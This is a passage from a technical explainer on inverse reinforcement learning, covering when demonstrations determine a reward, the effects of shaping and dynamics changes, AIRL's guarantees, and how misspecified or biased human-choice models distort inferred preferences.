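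Cao and colleagues also showed that any function $v$ can replace $V$ in the last equation. Each choice of $v$ gives a different reward that fits the policy perfectly. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ entries but a policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so $n$ of the reward's degrees of freedom are undetermined. For a map like Pittsburgh's, with 300,000 states, that would be 300,000 degrees of freedom. The taxi study avoided most of this ambiguity by assuming a reward with 22 features.

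Setting $v = 0$ gives the extreme case, $r = \log\pi$. This reward perfectly fits any behaviour in which every action has nonzero probability, including a reflex or a random number generator. As in the button example, its soft value is zero everywhere, so an agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one future to another. A perfect fit to someone's choices is therefore no evidence that they were planning.

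The theorem fixes the scale of the reward only because it assumes the demonstrator's level of randomness is known. If that level is unknown, a careless person with strong preferences looks the same as a careful one with weak preferences.

### When the differences start to matter

Fu and colleagues give a three-state example, adapted here to a courier's rounds. The left road from the depot leads to customer A, where each visit earns a reward of 1, and the right road leads to customer B, where each visit earns $-1$. After either visit the courier returns to the depot. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ equal to 1 at A, $-1$ at B and 0 at the depot, shaping gives a reward of $+1$ for turning left, $-1$ for turning right and 0 at either customer. The total reward for each round trip is unchanged.

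Then roadworks swap the roads. An agent planning with the true reward now turns right, but one planning with the shaped table still turns left, arrives at B and loses 1 on every trip.

The damage has a simple formula. If the dynamics change from $P$ to $P'$, the shaped table produces the same behaviour as the reward

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P'(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,\Phi(s').$$

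The error is zero where an action has the same consequences as before, and small where they have changed only a little. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related guarantee that a reward learned from one demonstrator carries over approximately to similar dynamics. Changing the discount factor can also introduce error, because the shaping term contains the old one.

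Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward must depend only on the current state to remain correct under every change of dynamics, but their proof rules out only rewards that depend on the action. By the 1999 theorem, adding a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, provided $s'$ is the next state actually reached. The bonus can alter the optimal policy in a new environment if it is attached to the action that led to $s'$ under the old dynamics.

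### Knowing the payoff of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with the anchor action described earlier. Putting its known reward $r(s,a_s)$ into the equation for $r$ gives

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log\pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

Each state has one such equation, and when $\gamma < 1$ the equations have exactly one solution. Once $V$ is known, the same equation gives the reward of every other action.

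In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, which Kang uses as an illustration, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its reward is set by the cost of a new one. This is a sensible choice because a new engine should cost about the same whatever the old one's mileage. The anchor's reward only has to be right up to a constant. If the analyst is wrong by the same amount in every state, every inferred reward shifts by that amount and no prediction changes. An error that varies between states adds a shaping term to the inferred rewards.

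However, the data can't test the assumption. Kang calls it a normalisation and not a restriction, meaning that it rules out no behaviour. Some reward will fit the demonstrations perfectly whatever payoffs the analyst assigns to the anchor, but that reward may still predict badly after a change, as the zero anchor did in the two-button example.

### Demonstrations in a second environment

Recordings of the same person under different dynamics $\tilde P$, or with a different discount $\tilde\gamma$, can supply evidence where the anchor supplies an assumption. A wrong reward that fits both sets of recordings must differ from the true one by shaping in each environment, so there must be functions $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ with

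$$\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\Psi(s') - \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action. Constant functions always satisfy this. Cao and colleagues prove that if nothing else does, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same condition by equating the shaped rewards of the two environments. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on this result, and their version is a test that a computer can run: the matrix of these equations must have rank $2|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

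Recordings made before and after the button swap pass the test, but the courier's recordings from before and after the roadworks fail it, because on both maps every visit to a customer follows a stop at the depot. With $\gamma = 1$, adding 2 to the depot's reward and subtracting 2 from each customer's leaves the total reward of every round trip unchanged. This change would matter if the courier could wait at the depot. Waiting earns nothing under the true reward but 2 per step under the altered one. A round trip to A earns 1 in total, so an agent trained on the altered reward would never leave the depot.

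Passing the rank test can also mean very little with finite data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, where the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions don't affect the next state. In the second, they matter only in state 0, where one action raises the probability of staying there by a small amount $\beta$. The two environments pass the rank test for every $\beta > 0$.

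With $\beta = 0.01$, a demonstrator with the true reward takes that action 49.8% of the time, and one with the reversed reward takes it 50.2% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 50,000 recorded choices in state 0. Confusing the two rewards would matter more if an agent in state 1 could choose between staying and leaving, because it would stay 66% of the time under the true reward and 36% under the reversed one.

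What matters is how different the environments are. The rewards that fit each environment form a flat sheet in the space of all rewards, and when the rank test passes, the two sheets meet only along the line of added constants. If they cross at a wide angle, a reward that nearly fits both has to be close to that line. If they are almost parallel, it can be far away. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with an angle $\theta_2$ and prove that the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to

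$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ bounds how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal under the learned reward. Halving a small angle quadruples the bound.

The bound's constant factor is so large that the bound is useless for planning a study. With $\gamma = 0.9$, four actions and rewards between $-1$ and 1, two of its factors alone multiply to about $8 \times 10^{15}$. The authors acknowledge that the constants are large and describe a worst case. Their simulations support the qualitative point. Two demonstrators crossed a grid with winds from different directions, and the learned reward transferred better when the winds were stronger. The same point helps to explain why Villin and colleagues, who chose the dynamics for each new demonstration, needed so few.

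A known deadline can substitute for a second environment. If no reward follows the last step, the differences in $\log\pi$ between actions at that step equal the differences in their immediate rewards. Earlier steps then show how much the demonstrator values where each action leads. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant in deterministic problems if, for example, every state is reachable from the start and it is possible to stay at the start for a step. The reward must be the same at every step, and the analyst needs enough demonstrations to estimate a separate policy for each amount of time remaining.

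### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the state, demonstrations from one environment may be enough to determine it up to a constant. Two state-only rewards that fit the same policy differ by $\gamma\sum P\,\Phi - \Phi(s)$, and in each state this difference must be the same for every action. Cao and colleagues prove that the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions whose expected value at the next step is, in every state, the same for all actions.

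Unlike an anchor, this assumption can fail a test. For a state-only reward to exist, some function $v$ must satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a_0)\big]v(s')$$

for every state and action, where $a_0$ is any fixed action. With several actions there are more equations than unknowns, so most policies have no solution. A mismatch larger than sampling error counts against the assumption.

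The restriction rules out preferences about the actions themselves, such as wanting to save effort or fuel, or disliking turns. An analyst can add the last action to the state, but the enlarged set of states must then meet the same condition.

### When AIRL's *g* is the true reward

AIRL uses this restriction when $g$, the reward part of its score $f$, depends on the state alone. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ then recovers the true reward up to a constant under certain conditions, which Kang restates more carefully. The true reward, $g$ and $h$ must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and training must reach its exact equilibrium, where $f = \log\pi_E$ on every transition. Every state must also be reachable in one step from some state, possibly itself. Finally, a chain of links must connect all the states, where two states are linked if a single state can lead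 to either of them in one step.

The proof compares two expressions for the soft advantage:

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Let $\Delta = h - V$. If $s$ can lead to both $x$ and $y$, the equations for the two transitions differ only in their next-state terms, so $\Delta(x) = \Delta(y)$. Chaining these equalities across linked states shows that $\Delta$ equals one constant $c$ everywhere, and substituting back gives $g = r + (1-\gamma)c$.

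Letting $g$ depend on the action brings back the whole shaping family, and breaking the links between states brings back part of it. The courier can travel only between the depot and customers, so no link joins the two kinds of state. The constant $c$ can then differ between them, which is the same freedom that would keep an agent waiting at the depot for ever.

Random dynamics make rewards harder to tell apart. Suppose that each evening a woman stays at home, goes to a bistro she values at 1, or flips a coin to choose between a poor restaurant worth 0 and an excellent one worth 2. After any meal she goes home. She picks the bistro and the coin equally often because their expected values are equal. Her reward depends only on the state, and all four places are linked because she can reach any of them from home.

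AIRL can fit her behaviour exactly and still get her reward wrong. The probability that she picks the coin doesn't depend on how it lands, so $f$ has to be the same after either result. That forces $h$ to be equal at the two restaurants, and then $g$ is equal at all three places to eat. The learned reward therefore implies that she doesn't care where she eats. If a new app let her choose a restaurant directly, this reward would predict that she chooses each one equally often, although she strongly prefers the excellent one.

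Most random environments wouldn't allow an exact fit, because $f$ varies with the next state and $\log\pi_E$ does not. Kang discusses a 2024 repair that makes $f$ compatible with random outcomes by replacing $h(s')$ with its average over the next states that a learned model predicts. Kang's analysis shows that the ambiguity remains. In the woman's case, the rewards 0, 1, 2 and the rewards 1, 1, 1 both fit perfectly after the repair. Choosing between them requires either an anchor or dynamics that meet the condition of Cao and colleagues, which hers don't.

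If training stops short of equilibrium, or the networks cannot represent the solution, $f$ partly reflects the competition between the current policy and the discriminator, and the equation the proof starts from no longer holds exactly. Real training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so the theorem describes, at best, what a good run approaches.

### The case that transfer usually works

Some researchers think these worries are exaggerated. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replace the linking condition with a rank condition. Let $\mathbf{P}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the demonstrator's choices. They argue that AIRL recovers a state-only reward, up to a constant, when $\mathbf{P} - I$ has rank $|S| - 1$ and $\gamma$ is close to 1. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse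 Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) draw each row of $\mathbf{P}$ at random, so that any state can lead to any other, and prove that the rank condition holds with high probability in large environments. On this view, the RL algorithm inside AIRL causes poor transfer.

The rank condition is too weak to support the conclusion. Averaging over actions removes the comparison between them, which is all a demonstrator's choices reveal. Cao and colleagues describe an environment with only one action. Watching someone act there gives no information about their reward, yet the transition matrix can easily have rank $|S| - 1$. The diner's matrix also has that rank.

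The optimistic conclusion holds in the setting that the random-matrix study models, but for a different reason. If every state has at least two actions with independently drawn random outcomes, the exact condition of Cao and colleagues is almost certain to hold. But the evidence is very weak. With 900 states, one of the sizes in the study's simulations, and soft values that vary by about 1 between states, the log odds between two actions are typically about 0.05, which is roughly a 51 to 49 split. The analyst therefore needs an enormous number of recordings even though the rank condition is met.

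The experiments are better evidence. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou learned rewards with AIRL using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains only on fresh trials from the current policy. They then trained new agents on those rewards with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old trials. They tested transfer between mazes, and from the standard simulated ant to one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. In all five tests, the new agents performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Using SAC instead of PPO to learn the rewards gave poor results.

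The first paper attributes SAC's failure to the entropy bonus in the algorithm's objective. The paper's proof assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward without such a bonus, so the proof doesn't apply to one who follows the soft choice rule. The second paper attributes the failure to noisier training caused by reusing old trials, which is a more plausible explanation here.

Kang's conditions guarantee an exact answer in the worst case, assuming unlimited data. The experiments show good approximate transfer in simulated mazes and walking tasks where the goal is a place or a direction. These results are a reason to try AIRL on similar problems, but not for studying choices between gambles.

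### Deciding what a dataset can support

Some predictions hold for every reward that fits, so they need none of these extra assumptions. If a known amount is added to the reward of some actions while the dynamics and discount stay the same, then

$$(r + \text{shaping}) + \text{change} = (r + \text{change}) + \text{shaping},$$

and the shaping theorem says that both sides produce the same behaviour. Removing an option is covered too, since it amounts to an infinitely large penalty.

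Suppose a driver turns left or right at a junction equally often. The right-hand road leads to her office. The left-hand road leads to a bridge, which she crosses 99% of the time to reach the office; the other 1% of the time she turns back to the junction. If the bridge closes, a policy copied from her driving still turns left half the time. Under the reward $r = \log\pi$, turning back has a low reward because it was rare, so an agent that plans with this reward and $\gamma = 1$ turns left only 0.5% of the time. Every other reward that fits the demonstrations gives the same 0.5% and the same loss of soft value at the junction, 0.69. The 0.5% figure depends on having enough recordings to estimate how often she turns back at the bridge.

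Rawat and Rust describe a study of a policy that could change both the rewards for actions and their consequences. Denmark's tax on new cars had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do, so economists estimated car owners' preferences and simulated one. If the cut changed only what each choice costs, and the value of money in units of reward were known, any reward that fit the data would give the same prediction. If it also changed how quickly cars lose their value, the dynamics would change, as in the courier example, and the prediction would depend on the extra assumptions used to choose a reward.

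For a given dataset, an analyst can proceed as follows.

1. Estimate the policy and the dynamics, and list the states and actions with few or no recordings. Any claim about the reward there rests on the chosen features.

2. Write down exactly what will change in the situation to be predicted. If the change only adds known amounts to rewards or removes options, use any reward that fits.

3. If actions will have new consequences, or the discount will differ, choose an assumption that has support outside the recordings: a known payoff, a stable reward across environments, or a reward on states alone. For a state-only reward, first check that one fits.

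4. Compute the singular values of the matrix for that assumption's equations. With two environments or a state-only reward, exactly one should be zero, for the added constant. If the next smallest is tiny compared with the largest, small errors in the estimated policy will become large errors in the reward.

5. If no assumption is defensible, try many functions $v$ in $r = \log\pi + v - \gamma\sum P\,v$, keep the rewards that are believable, and run the prediction with each. A conclusion that holds for all of them is safer to report than one from a single fit, and if they disagree, the range of answers is the result.

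## What the methods assume about how well people choose

Every reward fitted so far depends on the soft choice rule, which gives action $a$ in state $s$ the probability $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. According to Gleave and Toyer, the rule assumes that the demonstrator maximises return plus an entropy bonus, so her worse choices count as random mistakes.

Both methods assume that a person favors actions with higher soft value but chooses with some randomness. An action with a soft value 1 unit below the best is 37% as likely as the best action, and one 3 units below is 5% as likely, so large mistakes are rare. The mistakes also don't favor any kind of action, because two actions with the same soft value are equally likely however else they differ. The methods otherwise assume that the person plans perfectly, which means she knows the dynamics, considers every option, discounts the future at the rate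 the analyst assumes, and allows for her own future randomness.

AIRL also assumes that demonstrators follow the soft choice rule. At the end of training, its score $f$ equals the log of the demonstrator's choice probabilities for any demonstrator, but we can interpret $f$ as a soft advantage and extract a reward from it only if the demonstrator follows that rule.

### Slips, variety or hidden motives

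The driver who took routes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 of 100 mornings fits the rule exactly, but the rule does not explain why her choices vary. She may prefer A and sometimes choose another route by mistake. She may enjoy variety, which is what an entropy bonus means if taken literally. Or she may have good reasons each morning that the data don't include, such as an errand near route B.

Economists usually assume hidden reasons. In their *random-utility* model, each option $a$ has an extra value $\varepsilon_a$ that the driver knows and the observer does not, and she always takes the option with the largest $Q_a + \varepsilon_a$. Suppose the extra values are independent draws from a *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right:

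$$\Pr(\varepsilon_a \le x) = \exp(-e^{-(x+\kappa)}),$$

where $\kappa \approx 0.577$ makes the average zero. Write $u = e^{-(x+\kappa)}$ and $S = \sum_i e^{Q_i}$. The probability that option $i$ is worth at most $x$ is then $\exp(-u\,e^{Q_i})$. Option $a$ wins if it is worth $x$ and all the others are worth less, so we multiply its density by the other options' probabilities and add up over $x$:

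$$\Pr(a \text{ wins}) = \int u\,e^{Q_a}\exp(-uS)\,dx = \int_0^\infty e^{Q_a}e^{-uS}\,du = \frac{e^{Q_a}}{S}.$$

This is the soft choice rule, derived for someone who never makes a mistake. The best option is worth at most $x$ with probability $\exp(-uS)$, which is the same Gumbel curve shifted right by $\log S$. The average value of the best option is therefore $\log S$, the soft value $V$, and the soft Bellman equations follow for longer tasks. Kang concludes that it is impossible to tell this model from the one with the entropy bonus using any record of states and actions.

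The hidden value of the chosen option averages $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$. When the driver takes C, its hidden value averages 2.30 units, equivalent to 4.8 minutes of driving at the fitted weight of 0.482 per minute. When she takes A, the average is equivalent to only 1.1 minutes.

The recordings fit each explanation equally well, but which one is true matters when someone wants to help her. Suppose a navigation app sends her down A every day. If she varies her route by mistake, the app saves her the equivalent of 0.8 minutes a trip. If she has reasons the recordings don't show, or likes variety, it leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 1.1 minutes a trip.

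Rawat and Rust doubt that people have a taste for variety, since it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention Matějka and McKay's alternative, in which entropy represents the effort of learning about the options, but it covers only one-off choices. The hidden-motive model also has a weakness, because it needs fresh, independent motives at every step. Economists make this assumption largely because it keeps the computation manageable, and a driver who delivers parcels along route B for a whole week violates it.

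### Noise and the strength of preferences

The formulas so far fix the amount of noise at 1. With a general noise level $\sigma$, the choice probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q/\sigma)$, and the soft Bellman equation divided by $\sigma$ reads

$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{\sigma} = \frac{r(s,a)}{\sigma} + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\log\sum_{a'}\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s',a')}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The model depends on the reward $r$ and the noise $\sigma$ only through the ratio $r/\sigma$, so doubling both changes nothing observable. A weight of $-0.482$ per minute therefore means that each minute of driving lowers the reward by 0.482 times this driver's noise. Another driver with a weight of $-0.964$ may dislike driving twice as much, or may choose with half as much noise.

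Ratios between weights don't depend on the noise level, because it cancels. The first driver still considers a turn as bad as 1.7 extra minutes. If the reward includes a price, we can express the noise level in money. For example, a weight of $-0.5$ per euro of toll means a noise level of €2. Comparing two people this way requires assuming that a euro matters equally to both.

The noise level also matters for predicting how choices would change if the noise did. If a clearer map halved the first driver's noise, each probability would be squared and rescaled, and her use of A would rise from 60% to 78%. If her variation came from errands instead, the map would not change how often she used A.

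### A false belief that fits perfectly

Systematic errors cause more trouble than noise. Route B takes 8 minutes and has two left turns, while A takes 10 minutes and has none. Suppose the driver wrongly believes that B also takes 10 minutes. In her mind the two routes then differ only in their turns, and the equations for the weights become

$$2\theta_{\text{turn}} = \log\tfrac{30}{60}, \qquad 2\theta_{\text{min}} + \theta_{\text{turn}} = \log\tfrac{10}{60}.$$

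The solution is $\theta_{\text{turn}} = -0.347$ and $\theta_{\text{min}} = -0.723$, so she would accept up to 0.48 extra minutes to avoid a turn. An analyst who assumes that she knows the real times would put this at 1.7 minutes, overestimating her dislike of turns by a factor of 3.6.

This mistake cannot be detected from the recordings, because both sets of weights reproduce 60, 30 and 10 exactly. Recording more trips would only make the wrong answer look more precise. But the two analyses make different predictions for the new road D, which takes 9 minutes and has one turn. The first predicts that she will use D on 30% of mornings, and the second predicts 47% if she knows how long D takes.

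More generally, for any time she might believe B takes, some pair of weights fits her choices, because there are three unknowns (the two weights and her belief) and only two independent frequencies. Asking her how long she thinks B takes supplies the missing number.

### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an analyst cannot infer a person's beliefs and biases along with their reward from behaviour alone. They define the *planner* $p$ as whatever turns a person's reward $R$ into a policy, including all of that person's rationality, ignorance and bias. An explanation of a policy $\pi$ is then any pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

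Behaviour alone rules out no reward. For any $R$, one can define a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, and the pair fits. The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and point to three very simple ones:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner is a fixed habit that produces $\pi$.
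- The person wants to perform exactly the actions in $\pi$ for their own sake, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any program for an explanation can also produce $\pi$ by running $p$ on $R$. Turning $\pi$ into one of these three pairs takes only a few more lines, so the three are always close in length to the shortest possible explanation. Reversing the signs in any explanation is just as easy. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. For the driver, the reversed explanation is that she loves long journeys and left turns and is reliably bad at getting them.

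Recordings from a second environment can remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping, but they don't help here, because the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour as the original on every map. The problem didn't arise in the earlier results because the soft choice rule had fixed the planner in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that a sensible explanation is substantially more complex. They support the conjecture with evidence that judgements of rationality vary. For instance, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. This variation suggests that such judgements use information beyond the behaviour itself, but it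 does not show how much.

Two explanations can also be "nearly as simple" as each other and still differ greatly in prior probability. A prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program makes an explanation about a million times more probable than one that is 20 bits longer. A small constant difference in length could therefore matter in principle. But there is no clear reason why it would favour the right explanation, since an instruction to pick the largest value is about as long as one to pick the smallest.

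Armstrong and Mindermann themselves respond that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a minimal set. The soft choice rule is a strong normative assumption because it specifies the whole planner.

The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, but it doesn't establish how strong they must be, and weaker assumptions can be enough for a particular question. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players that takes the reward as known, because a server presumably wants to win the game. This made it possible to infer what the servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. Researchers can also ask people directly. The theorem still applies, because speech is behaviour, but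 assuming that the driver answers honestly when asked how long B takes is much easier to defend than a complete model of her mind.

### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human choice is exactly right, so we need to know how much an error in the model affects the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) treat the assumed model as a function $f$ from rewards to policies and the person's real behaviour as another such function, $g$. With unlimited data, the analyst infers a reward $\hat R$ such that $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward.

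Skalse and Abate count the inferred reward $\hat R$ as correct if it ranks all policies in the same order as $R^*$. Two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling, and changes that leave the expected immediate reward of each action the same. Skalse and Abate prove that a model tolerates an error only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for a reward with the same ranking as the true one. The model tolerates a wrong noise level, because that only rescales the reward. It does not tolerate the false belief about route B, because route A is better at 1.7 minutes per turn and route B is better at 0.48.

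That analysis treats every change in the ranking of policies as a failure, however slight. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error instead. To compare two rewards, they replace each with the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and by changes that preserve expected immediate rewards, rescale both replacements to length 1, and take half the distance between them. The result ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

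A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If a demonstrator's discount factor is 0.98 and the analyst assumes 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 13% of its full value in her decisions but 37% in the model. The analyst will conclude that she values the reward about a third as much as she does. Whether her impatience is a bias or part of what she wants is a normative question.

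Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, and the squared error in the inferred reward parameters can still exceed half of the largest possible value. The proof adds very narrow spikes of probability at exactly the recorded actions. The spikes barely change the demonstrator's overall behaviour, but the likelihood depends only on the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider this construction unlikely in practice, which is reasonable, since people do not choose their biases to fit a dataset.

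Their positive result is a bound. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter vector and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real policy $\pi^*$ and the model's policy $\tilde\pi$, both taken at the true reward. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the parameters change, and it must be positive in every state. A better model then guarantees a better reward.

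The condition is hard to meet. For a single choice with a linear reward, the curvature is the covariance of the features across the options, so with $k$ weights, $c$ can be positive only if there are at least $k+1$ options. With two weights and a left-or-right junction, $c$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, but the bounds can be very loose. With four actions, rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 800 for an error of 0.01 in the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics. The divergence in the false-belief example is only 0.25, yet that is enough to change 0.48 to 1.7.

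An analyst cannot measure this divergence from the recordings either, because it depends on the unknown true reward. With the driver's real weights and the real travel times, the model predicts that she takes B on 65% of mornings, but she actually takes it on 30%. Fitting hides this discrepancy by adjusting the weights until the predictions match the recordings.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the optimistic view within narrow limits. The error in the inferred reward rose steadily with the error in the model of the demonstrator, without sudden jumps. In three small grid worlds, an agent could go for a distant goal, whose value had to be inferred, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated that chance or were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, the position of the landing pad had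 to be inferred, and the simulated demonstrators misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning.

The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a clone on the pooled recordings to stand in for a human policy. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the clone, the inferred pad position became more accurate.

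Each of these tests had one unknown number to infer. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' theory assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. For example, a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's guarantees must also hold for every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues study cases where the data determine the reward well. Their optimism is therefore most relevant when the reward has a few weights and the data include varied choices, and least relevant when the reward is a large neural network.

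### When biases make preferences easier to infer

An imperfectly rational demonstrator can be more informative than a perfectly rational one. If the driver had taken A every day, her choices would have shown only that she dislikes a turn at least as much as an extra minute of driving. Her inconsistency made the estimate of 1.7 possible, provided that the soft choice rule is right.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this idea more widely by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Their simulated people overestimated their control over events, expected good or bad luck, felt losses more than gains, cared only about the most intense moment, planned only a few steps ahead, or discounted the future too steeply. Others were *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning here that they chose noisily and allowed for that noise when valuing later steps, but received no entropy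 bonus.

The researchers tested each type of bias on 20 random problems with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. They computed the exact probability of each reward given up to 30 recorded steps. When the observer knew the bias, every type except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed the reward better than rational behaviour did, and strong optimism revealed it best.

A driving simulation shows why. A car had to merge into traffic, and the observer had to tell four possible rewards apart, starting with a 25% probability for each.

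| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained (nats) | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.562 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.004 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so her driving revealed almost nothing about her preferences. The short-sighted drivers revealed theirs because they left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed.

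The benefit depends on modelling the bias. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, inference became much worse, and sometimes worse than ignoring the demonstrations. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modelling a short planning horizon as steep discounting also worked better than assuming only noise. The study used only simulated people, so it shows that rough models of bias can help, but not which biases real demonstrators have.

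### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

One remedy is to model the demonstrator's error directly. According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy, Dragan and Levine learned the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics in 2018 and obtained a more accurate reward. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn an unspecified bias from demonstrations of several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group found this difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues add that the gain over assuming noise was very limited, and that Shah's group attributed this to the learned neural planner, which was less reliable than exact planning. Modelling one suspected bias is therefore more likely to work than trying to learn all of them.

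Another remedy is to rank the demonstrations. T-REX fits a reward under which higher-ranked trajectories tend to have higher returns. If trajectories $i$ and $j$ have returns $R_i$ and $R_j$, the model assigns probability $e^{R_i}/(e^{R_i} + e^{R_j})$ to $i$ being better. Since the ranking shows the direction in which reward increases, the learned policy can outperform the best demonstration. D-REX generates its own ranked trajectories by adding increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy, on the assumption that noisier behaviour is worse.

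Rankings can make poor demonstrations useful. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026), adding suboptimal student records to the training data made the learned policies worse when the method ignored quality, and better when it took quality into account. But a ranking can contain the mistakes of the person who made it. If the driver ranks her own trips while believing that B takes 10 minutes, her ranking contains the same mistake as her choices.

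A third approach does without a model of choice. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the analyst to declare how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible return. Let $G_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. For a demonstrator with policy $\pi_k$ and declared shortfall $\epsilon_k$, the method keeps every reward that satisfies

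$$\max_\pi G_r(\pi) - G_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k,$$

and then keeps only the rewards that satisfy this condition for all the demonstrators.

The driver's trips average 9.6 minutes and 0.7 turns. If a turn costs her $b$ minutes, her habits cost $9.6 + 0.7b$ on average, while her best route costs 10 or $8 + 2b$, whichever is less. Suppose the analyst declares that she loses at most one minute a trip. The inequality then gives

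$$0.46 \le b \le 2.0.$$

This range includes both 0.48 and 1.7, so it holds with or without the false belief. If a colleague with the same preferences always takes B and loses at most 0.2 minutes by doing so, then $b$ is at most 1.1. Together, the two drivers' choices put $b$ between 0.46 and 1.1, even if neither driver chooses optimally.

The range depends heavily on the declared limits. If the analyst had allowed the first driver only half a minute, the range would have been 0.85 to 1.29, which excludes both 0.48 and 1.7. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits never exclude the true reward, and someone has to justify that assumption for each demonstrator. A constant reward also always remains in the set, so the method needs another rule for choosing a useful reward.

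Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can all favour the truly best policy even when no demonstrator comes close to it. This requires every seriously misleading reward to conflict with at least one demonstrator's limit. They also construct cases where maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while their own method's error shrinks towards zero, though these cases don't show how often this happens. Their method also did better in experiments on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model.

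### Telling the kinds of error apart

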